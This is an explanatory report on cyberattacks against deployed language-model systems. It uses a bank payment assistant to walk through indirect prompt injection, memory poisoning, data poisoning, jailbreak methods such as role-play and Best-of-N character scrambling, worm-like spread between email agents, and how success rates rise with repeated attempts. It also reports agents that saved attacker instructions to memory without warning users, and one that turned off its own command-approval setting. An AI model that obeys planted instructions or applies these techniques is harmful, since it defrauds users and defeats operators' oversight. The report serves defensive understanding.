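# Cybersecurity risks to deployed AI models: why they can be attacked repeatedly and how that shapes deployment decisions

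## What is a deployed language model, and what can an attacker want from it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. To train one, a company runs an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts well how text continues. Further training makes it answer questions and follow requests. A model is deployed when customers, employees or other programs can send it text and get answers. Other software then gives it instructions and documents, and often carries out the actions it proposes.

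A deployed model may have access to someone's bank records or be able to send email, which gives outsiders a reason to interfere with it. Anyone who can get text to the model has some chance of changing what it does. The study of such interference, *adversarial machine learning*, is older than chatbots. By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past learned email filters by adding harmless words to their messages. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, points out in a taxonomy of attacks that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, while nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Developers instead adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

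### The parts of a deployment

The core of a deployed language model is its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish them, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send text to the model and receive its answers. Many products are built on a fairly small number of models, so a weakness in one model can affect every product that uses it, and each product adds weaknesses of its own.

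Suppose a bank rents a model in this way and builds an assistant with it. Customers can type requests in the bank's app, and the assistant also reads the emails and attachments they send to the bank. It looks up their accounts, drafts replies and prepares payments. A clerk releases or rejects each payment. A customer asks in the app to pay the builder's invoice she emailed yesterday.

An ordinary program, the *harness*, assembles the text that the model works from. It starts with the *system prompt*, in which the bank's programmers have written what the assistant is for and what it must not do. It then adds notes from *memory* (a store of facts from earlier exchanges), the customer's message, and *retrieved documents*, which here are yesterday's email, the invoice and the bank's rules on payments. A *classifier*, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks suspicious content, may check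 both this text and the model's answer. The model writes either a reply or a request to use one of its *tools*, here the account look-up and the payment form. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue, repeating this until the payment is ready for the clerk. A model that can act through tools like this is an *agent*. The system also depends on servers, databases, passwords and access keys, as any online service does.

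The model's developer decides how to train it, and the bank decides what it may access. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, suggests that the bank's decisions are at least as important as the developer's. According to the brief, a malicious instruction does little in an agent that has few permissions and is closed off from other systems, but the same instruction could cause a data leak or unauthorised changes in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords.

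The harness handles the system prompt, the message and the invoice as separate items, but the model receives them as one sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments it works with. Labels can mark where the bank's instructions end and the builder's invoice begins, but the labels are also tokens. Training makes the model likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model has no inherent category of "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separation.

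### Where an attacker could enter

The most obvious way to reach the bank's assistant is through the chat window in the app. A customer, or a thief with a customer's login, can type anything there. An input that gets the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent is called a *jailbreak*.

People can reach the assistant by email without a login. Someone who tampers with the builder's invoice could add white text on a white background telling the assistant to use a different account number. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. The attacker doesn't need access to the system and only has to write something that it will later read.

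A successful injection can still affect the assistant after it has processed the email that carried it. If the assistant saves the false account number to memory as the builder's new details, next month's payment will also go to the wrong account, even if that month's emails contain nothing suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum calls this memory poisoning. An attacker can also reach the assistant through its tools, because whatever a tool returns goes straight into the text the model works from. If the bank uses an outside company's service to check invoices, someone who breaks into that company could send the assistant instructions through the service's results.

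Some attackers tamper with a model before the bank has chosen it. *Data poisoning* means planting material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. It can leave a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, and NIST describes how an attacker might buy lapsed web addresses on a published list of training sources and put new content there. The bank would have no easy way to tell that its model had been trained on poisoned data.

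The remaining ways to attack the system are familiar from ordinary computing. An employee with the right permissions can edit the system prompt. An attacker with stolen credentials can reach the servers, the customer database or the model's API without going through the assistant. The classifiers mainly serve to block attacks, but they are also learned systems and make mistakes.

It is hard to say which of these matters most. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the main risks to language-model applications. For its latest list, OWASP (2026) checked practitioners' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).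 OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would look the same if criminals had so far found easier ways to make money, and we can't tell from incident data which explanation is correct. The evidence is clearer for "excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and expert opinion closely matches the incident record.

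### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers describe the damage by the property an attack breaks. *Integrity* means that a system does what its owner intends and nobody has tampered with it. The recruiter's tool loses integrity when a hidden line in a CV wins the candidate an interview, and the bank's assistant loses it when a stranger's account number ends up on the payment to the builder.

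*Confidentiality* means that only those entitled to information can get it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender, with hidden instructions telling the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. At the bank, an attacker might want another customer's balance or the secrets of the companies involved: the system prompt, the training data or the weights. The weights are worth stealing because a thief can then run the model without its developer. NIST classifies all of these under "privacy". Its taxonomy also lists indirect prompt injection under all three properties, so readers can infer little about an attacker's goal from an attack's name.

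*Availability* means that legitimate users can get an answer when they need one. An attacker can flood a model with requests, or send fewer requests that each take a lot of computation to answer. Language models are unusually exposed to this because every answer costs money to produce and cloud companies charge by use. An attacker who cannot take the service offline can still run up the operator's bill, which OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls "denial of wallet". For example, a script that sends the bank's assistant thousands of very long attachments would leave the bank with a stalled queue, a large bill or both. OWASP moved this group of attacks from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list.

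Thieves can do the same harm by stealing the access key that identifies a company's programs to the model's provider. In this trade, called LLMjacking, some groups steal the keys, while others pool the access and resell it to criminals. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* describes a company of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Over two days in February, someone used its key to make $82,314 worth of requests. These cases were bad enough to reach an incident-response team or the press, so they show how large a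 loss can get rather than the typical loss. Quotas limit the damage, but a hard spending limit partly replaces the financial loss with an outage, because the company's own customers get no answers once the thief has used up the allowance.

### Who attacks

Attackers differ in what they can reach, what they can spend and what they want.

| Attacker | Access | Means | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
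| Curious user | The chat window | Spare time and a cheap or free account | To see what the model will say, or to read its system prompt |
| Criminal | The chat window, any email address, stolen keys | From almost nothing to the resources of a syndicate | Payments, customer records, model access to resell |
| Competitor | Paying accounts, sometimes thousands | A company's research budget | Answers with which to train a rival model |
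| Insider | Whatever the job already allows | Very little | Money, revenge or a favour to someone outside |
| State | All of the above, plus break-ins, recruited staff and suppliers | Up to $1 billion for one top-priority operation | Weights, personal records, the ability to disrupt |

The figure for states comes from a five-class scale that the research organisation RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The lowest class is amateurs, including hobbyists and people who launch untargeted attacks in bulk. Professional hackers making a moderate effort come next, and then a mixed class of crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The highest class covers operations on the scale of a thousand experts working for years with a state's infrastructure. RAND warns against judging such attackers by the price of one attack, because they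 build tools and footholds once and use them many times. It also expects the public record to understate what they do, since most of their operations never come to light.

RAND designed the scale for weight theft, and it fits attacks through text rather badly. Emailing a bank takes no skill, so a patient amateur can put words in front of the assistant just as an intelligence service can, though the service will be better at getting past the classifiers and at using what it finds. Money and expertise matter far more for reaching the servers than for sending text.

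A competitor needs only accounts to copy some of a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer might also reach.

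Insiders are hard to place in a ranking of attackers by capability, because their employer has already given them access that other attackers must work to get. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about many routes of attack but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research secrets, reports that experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. Some of those routes involve no disloyalty, such as an employee saying too much at a conference. Know-how leaks more easily than a large file of weights, so the finding applies only partly to a deployed model. It does apply to a system prompt, or to a clerk's knowledge of which payments nobody checks.

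### Attacks on a model and attacks with one

The attacks described so far target the deployment. When a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing emails to the bank's customers, by contrast, the model works as its user wishes and the victims are other people. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction and excludes cyberattacks carried out with agents from its scope. The distinction matters in practice because changes to the bank's own assistant will not stop a fraudster who uses another model.

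A jailbreak is an attack on a model that lets the attacker use it against other people. If the fraudster's model refuses to write the emails because its developer trained it to refuse, the fraudster has to jailbreak it before using it against the customers. NIST puts such attempts in a separate category, "misuse enablement", alongside the three security properties. Under the definition used here, they also count as breaches of integrity, because the owner meant the restriction to hold.

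The separate category is still useful because the victim is different. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the harm falls on the user or the company running the model. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and any serious harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. This changes the company's incentive to defend against each attack. If an injection makes a bank's assistant pay the wrong builder, the bank has an angry customer and a loss to cover. If a user jailbreaks the same assistant into writing a scam aimed at another bank's customers, the first bank may be embarrassed, but others bear the losses.

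## How can text that a model reads take over what it does?

Users were the first people to attack chatbots with text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term *prompt injection* to September 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison used it for messages that got a model to drop its instructions and do something else. This looked like a fairly minor problem, because the person who typed the message also received the odd answer.

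In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found that Bing Chat, an assistant in Microsoft's web browser, would follow instructions that someone else had put in a page the user had open, even when the user couldn't see them. They named this indirect prompt injection. They said attackers could use it to steal data, get a model to copy instructions into its own memory, or send emails that get an assistant to send the same instructions to more people. Researchers have since demonstrated all three.

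### An injection, step by step

A thief who had broken into the builder's email account could have hidden the account number in the invoice, along with a request not to mention the change in any reply. The thief wouldn't know when, or whether, the bank's assistant would read the file.

The harness fetches the email only when the customer asks the assistant to pay. It then extracts the text of the invoice and adds it to the model's input. Extraction often discards colour, size and position, so a line that was invisible on the page now looks like any other. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 injections from real web pages, gave them to 13 models in several formats and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on the page's HTML code, which contains clues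 about what is hidden. Part of the gap arose only because the code was too long for some models, which produced no usable answer.

The thief's line is now in the same sequence of tokens as the bank's rules and the customer's request, and it reads like one more instruction. An invoice is a hard case because the customer did ask the assistant to take the payment details from it. A false account number with a plausible explanation might be enough, even if nothing in the invoice looks like an order. Greshake and colleagues observed that in more complicated attacks, an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps.

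Next, the model writes a request to the payment form with the builder's name, the right amount and the thief's account number. The harness runs the request because the assistant has permission to prepare payments for this customer. The thief, who has no such permission, has in effect used the customer's.

Finally, the assistant replies that the payment to the builder is ready, which would not worry the customer. The clerk could catch the fraud by comparing the payment's account number with the one visible on the invoice, but the name and amount are correct and the clerk may have hundreds of payments to release.

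Users of some products often don't see what an agent does on their behalf. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents such as OpenClaw, which can handle someone's email, calendar and files. These agents normally keep their tool calls and intermediate reasoning out of the chat, and developers treat any that appear there as a bug. Some products let users turn on a display of tool calls, but an agent that works all day makes more of them than most people will read.

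### The comparison with database injection

Prompt injection takes its name from an older attack, SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Programmers used to build these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, such as a surname to look up. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a surname could add their own command, and the database would run it, which let an attacker copy or change every record.

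Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, so it never treats the text as part of the command.

A language model has no equivalent of the slot. Labels around the invoice don't create one, because they are tokens too, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Even a model that recognises an attack may still comply. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, a model pointed out the injected instruction and then followed it.

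David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, the security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the people who build a system around one should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can then do. They can restore part of the missing separation outside the model by restricting which actions untrusted text can influence, though this makes the system less useful.

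Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but mainly because it understates the damage. An attack on a database usually stays in the database, while an agent that follows injected instructions can misuse any tool or account it can access. They also point out that the result varies from run to run. Attackers therefore can't rely on an injection working, but a company whose assistant has ignored one can't assume it will ignore the same one next time.

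SQL injection also shows how long a known weakness can last. David C says those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because companies had built databases into their websites before most of them took precautions. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way, but they have no complete fix to adopt later.

### Why refusals can fail

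A model that refuses to write a scam email is able to write one. It refuses because its developer trained it on many examples of requests to refuse, which made it likely to refuse similar ones. The model doesn't check a list of permissions, as a program does when a computer denies someone access to a file.

A jailbreak makes a forbidden request look unlike the examples the model was trained to refuse. Users have asked for forbidden material as part of a story, told the model to play a character without rules, spelled out words in pictures made of keyboard characters, and approached a topic gradually over many messages. In 2023 researchers found strings of characters that got several models to comply when added to a request. Developers train their models against the jailbreaks they know about, so any particular one tends to stop working. Brodt and colleagues expect new ones to keep appearing,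 because training makes a model likely to refuse but doesn't guarantee it.

An attacker who wants something the model would normally refuse can include a jailbreak in an indirect injection. Often the attacker doesn't need one, because the request is for something the assistant is meant to do, such as preparing a payment or forwarding an email, and the only thing wrong with it is who made it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection against injection.

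### How one injection lasts and spreads

Brodt and colleagues, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that prompt injections have come to resemble malicious software, and call them *promptware*. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe break-ins to computer networks.

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
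| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | A web page that Bing Chat read (2023) |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes a refusal or restriction | Role-play instructions in an email (2024) |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files and tools that the attack could use | An attack on a test application (2024) |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | False entries in ChatGPT's memory (2024) |
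| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the internet | ChatGPT checking a page on the code-sharing site GitHub (2024) |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or programs | Emails that copied themselves between assistants (2024) |
| Actions on objective | Theft, fraud or sabotage | Code run through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant (2025) |

Few attacks need every stage. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies and report in their abstract that at least 21 reached four or more stages. They give 15 in their introduction, but their case-by-case table supports the higher number. The attacks from 2023 had two or three stages, and several later ones had five. Nearly all of these cases come from researchers, who have good reasons to look for long, impressive chains, so the trend is better evidence of what has become possible than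 of what criminals do.

Persistence matters most for an ordinary user because the harm can come after the conversation in which the agent read the malicious text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address to memory, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. A filter that examined the later conversation would find an ordinary request and an ordinary note from memory. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve such notes without checking where they came from. Defences built for ordinary prompt injection do poorly against these attacks. The same study rates notes about how to carry out a task as more dangerous targets than notes of facts, because they directly govern the agent's actions.

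Zhang and colleagues tested a harder attack, in which the attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. The email had to plant a false memory, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply, and change what the agent did in a later session. They trained a second model to write such emails using a copy of a typical agent, then tested the emails on agents it had not practised on. The emails met all three conditions in 49 of 56 test cases against OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Many personal agents also check the inbox on a schedule, so the user may not be present when the email arrives. The user could look through the agent's memory afterwards, but there is a lot of it after a few weeks, and some products store it in a form that people can't easily read.

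These were test inboxes, and attacks may succeed less often in real ones. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mentions a January 2026 paper on agents for medical records, which found that an earlier memory attack had high success rates because it was tested under idealised conditions.

An injection can also last by changing an agent's configuration files. Programming agents read their settings and standing instructions from these files at the start of a session, and many can also edit them. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* covers a series of attacks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. In one, planted text got GitHub Copilot to change its settings so that it stopped asking the user to approve commands, which let the attacker run programs on the user's computer. People who want to misuse a model also plant configuration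 files to jailbreak their own agents. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the lasting way around the restrictions on commercial models, since the agent loads the file in every session and treats it as trusted.

A shared document can carry an injection to a whole organisation. In December 2025 researchers showed that they could extract company data from Google's Gemini Enterprise by sharing a document or sending a calendar invitation. Nobody had to click on anything, because the assistant found the file while answering an employee's question. A planted document takes effect only when a question leads the assistant to retrieve it, whereas an entry in a memory that the agent always loads affects every conversation.

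Agents can also infect each other. In March 2024 researchers built Morris II, an email worm whose text got an assistant to copy it into the messages the assistant sent. Another assistant that read one of those messages did the same. The attacker writes one email, and the number of infected assistants depends on how many people use assistants to exchange mail. Morris II was an experiment, and no worm of this kind is known to have spread among the public.

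### Injection outside the laboratory

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four pieces of research from July 2026 and attributes the attacks in them to the same flaw. Only one of the attacks is clearly an injection through text. Researchers emailed an agent connected to a real inbox, and in more than half of cases the agent saved their instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user.

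The security company Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could forge a mouse click to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome run one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read email and documents. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw in the current version and reported that Anthropic had not fixed it by July 14. By default, the user still has to approve the task, and Hexnode (2026) knew of no real attack that used the flaw as of July 16. Another team cheaply poisoned a model that anyone can download, which is a form of tampering with the weights. A team at PromptArmor studied changes in connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, rather than carrying out an attack. It found that 931 of the 2,517 connectors it tracked changed within six weeks, so a company's check of what its assistant can do might soon be out of date.

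This difference affects how the problems can be fixed. A program can check whether a click came from a person, and a proper check would fix the flaw in Claude for Chrome, much as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a database. There is no similar check for which sentences in an email an agent should believe. Researchers produced all four findings, and nobody reported a victim.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections and found 15,387 on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Human visitors couldn't see about 87% of them. The sites' own operators had written most of the injections, and many were defensive. Over 4,000 were requests that AI systems not reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,000 were meant to detect bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. The largest group, nearly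 9,000, was meant to disrupt the programs reading the page, usually by getting them to produce nonsense. Only 13 were requests for secrets. Most people seem to have copied their wording, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

Google ran into a related difficulty when it scanned the public web for injections in April 2026, because much of what its searches found was harmless, including examples quoted in research papers. Neither study could include private email or company documents, where a thief would have more to gain, so the low count of attempted thefts is only mildly reassuring.

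Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, reports that its detections of long malicious prompts inside organisations rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. It takes this as a sign that indirect injection is increasing, because instructions planted in documents tend to be longer than those people type into a chat. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because long prompts can also come from other sources. The detections also don't show whether the attacks would have worked.

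Criminals are at least interested in such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, sold in closed forums from about $150 a month, that add hidden instructions to emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. One of the PDFs passed as clean on VirusTotal, which runs files through many virus scanners, because its only malicious content was a sentence. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would necessarily interpret that sentence as the seller intended. It had not seen criminals use such methods on a large scale, and suspects that they have little reason to while tricking people still works so well. The one concrete case it cites, from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, involved scammers who hid text in a web page so that an AI system that reviews advertisements would approve the page.

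Confirmed losses are harder to find. According to Brodt and colleagues, the first case with a real financial impact came in November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each attempt and the money was the prize. The player also wrote to the agent directly, so the case isn't an example of indirect injection.

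A more recent case involves a large company rather than a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent to run routine queries through the Chinese cloud provider's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return a long block of English text instead of the normal answer. The text contained a request for the agent to send back the user's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address, and the agent's own instructions and list of tools. The developer did not supply any of this information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

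On December 2, 2026, Alibaba Cloud said that the text was a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop sending such prompts. The company did not explain why the developer had also received the text in reply to a single request. The developer's checks indicated that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers over a connection with a valid security certificate, so a rule that let the agent trust only authenticated replies from established suppliers would not have blocked these instructions.

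## Why can the same model be attacked again and again?

A human clerk who received the same false invoice every morning would remember the first one, warn colleagues and start checking account numbers by phone. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that people resist manipulation partly because they remember who has cheated them and partly because they stop and ask a manager when something feels wrong. Language models tend to give an answer instead. People can still be fooled, and Schneier and Raghavan mention a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their staff. But each attempt took a long phone call, and the scammer could hardly have tried the same manager a thousand times.

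Attackers can also use an ordinary software bug repeatedly, but only until the developer fixes it and the company using the software installs the patch. Fixes are less effective against prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people wrote emails meant to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message its user hadn't asked for. After the first round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked the emails already used, along with close paraphrases. In the second round, contestants still found about 3,700 different emails that got a model to send the message. The best detectors flagged nearly all of these, and nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the two models to trick. The changes made success much rarer, but new wording could still trick the models. OpenAI conceded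 in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### What stays the same between attempts

A deployed model's weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them. Conversations don't change them, so until the developer intervenes, a model that has just followed a malicious instruction is no less likely to follow it next time. The developer can train a later version on the attack, and can add a classifier or change the system prompt in the meantime.

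Companies that build on the same model share its weights, so wording that tricks one company's assistant has a fair chance of working on the others, though different instructions, tools and filters will stop some attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 warns that a single malicious text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. If such a text worked only 1% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, about 100 of them would follow the attacker's instruction.

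The harness doesn't normally add earlier failed attacks to the model's input in a new session, so an attacker who gets a refusal can close the conversation and start another with no trace of the first. An assistant with a memory might save a note about a suspicious request, but that note would not normally appear in another customer's session. A bank can record suspicious messages and act on them, but it has to build that system outside the model.

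### Random outputs and cheap retries

Brodt and colleagues pointed out that the result of an injection varies from run to run. This happens because a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2-7B, a small, older model whose weights anyone can download. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged and without a jailbreak, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. In their main tests, which tried each plain request only once, none succeeded. With 100 tries, half of the requests produced at least one answer that a stricter automated judge counted as harmful.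 A cruder judge, which only checked for common refusal phrases, counted a success for every request, but some of the answers it accepted were incoherent or off topic. Even the lower figure may be a little high, because a judge that reads 100 answers has 100 chances to mistake a harmless one for a harmful one.

Agents vary in the same way. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports trying five injections on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The injections' goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Their average success rate rose from 57% when CAISI tried each one once to 80% when it tried each one 25 times.

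Attackers can do better by changing the input slightly on each attempt. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) made this approach well known and tested it on the leading models of the time. A program altered a harmful request at random, for example by changing capital letters or scrambling some characters, and sent it to the model. It repeated this until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With up to 100 altered versions of each request, it answered 41%. With up to 10,000, it answered 78% and GPT-4o answered 89%. Hughes and colleagues checked the apparent successes by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't explain these figures.

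Altering the requests mattered far more than repetition alone. After 500 attempts on GPT-4o, altered requests had succeeded 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unchanged. Yet the successful versions didn't work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent one again, it produced a harmful answer only about one time in five. The models they tested have long since been replaced, but Anthropic later used a Best-of-N attacker, with 100 attempts in each test environment, to measure the security of its browser agent.

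Removing the randomness from a model's output isn't enough to stop repeated attacks, because attackers can still vary their wording. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked a model that only chooses from a list of options, such as whether a customer's message is positive or negative, and always gives the same answer to the same input. With a filter in front of the model, the average malicious sentence made it choose the attacker's option on 18% of items. On 84% of items, at least one of 34 malicious sentences worked.

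Repeated attacks take little money or human effort. Running Best-of-N with 100 altered versions on GPT-4o cost $9 in 2024 and succeeded on about half of the requests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used one language model to attack another, with up to ten attempts at each forbidden request. The attacking model wrote a prompt, read the reply and revised the prompt. This took about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card. A program like this can run all night because it needs no human help.

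### Attacks that work on other models

An attack may keep working after a company switches to another model. Abdelnabi and colleagues took emails from their contest and replayed them unchanged on models that the contestants had never attacked. The emails succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They also succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. In older tests, fewer than 5% of attacks on that model had succeeded. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a data-analysis task instead of an inbox to manage, the emails still worked 37% of the time, compared with 58% in the original setting.

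Bayoumi and colleagues got a very different result. Of the attacks that had beaten a defended version of Qwen2.5-7B, only 7% also worked on Llama-3.1-8B behind the same defence. They replayed each attack only once, so some would have failed by chance even on the original model. The kind of attack probably matters too. Many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague, and a model that is useful in an office has to respond to such messages. A prompt that a program has adjusted to one model's replies may depend more on that model's quirks. Attackers can also find attacks that transfer by trying many of them on several models and keeping those that work on most.

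### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

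An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and about a 60% chance in 90, even though each attempt is no more likely to work than the last.

The tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 can be used to check this formula. The security company Gray Swan collected attacks from a contest, kept those that worked on several models, and measured how often they succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reports the results for five models. The table compares them with the formula's predictions, which are based on each model's single-attempt rate.

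| Model | One attempt, measured | Ten attempts, predicted | Ten attempts, measured | Hundred attempts, predicted | Hundred attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |
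| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes these attacks as "very strong", so an average malicious email would succeed less often. Newer models also resist such attacks better. The formula is roughly right at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred, and it overestimates for every model.

This happens because some targets are harder than others. The formula uses a 4.7% chance of success for every attempt on every target, but 4.7% is only an average. Attacks on easy targets succeed early, and further attempts on those targets add nothing to the count. After that, only successes against the hard targets can raise the count, and each attempt on those has well below a 4.7% chance of success.

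Mathematicians call the general rule *Jensen's inequality*. As *p* rises, the chance that all *k* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For any curve that bends this way, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. So when targets differ in difficulty, the average failure rate is higher than the formula gives for a target of average difficulty, and the average success rate is lower.

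The Opus 4.5 results closely match a simple hypothetical case in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The match doesn't prove that the other 37% of targets were safe. They may only have been very hard to attack, and the difference would matter to an attacker willing to make more attempts. Between ten and a hundred attempts, the share of targets not yet successfully attacked fell from 66% to 37%. If it kept falling by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in attempts, the attacker would have succeeded against about 79% of targets after a thousand attempts, whereas in the hypothetical case the figure would stay at 63%.

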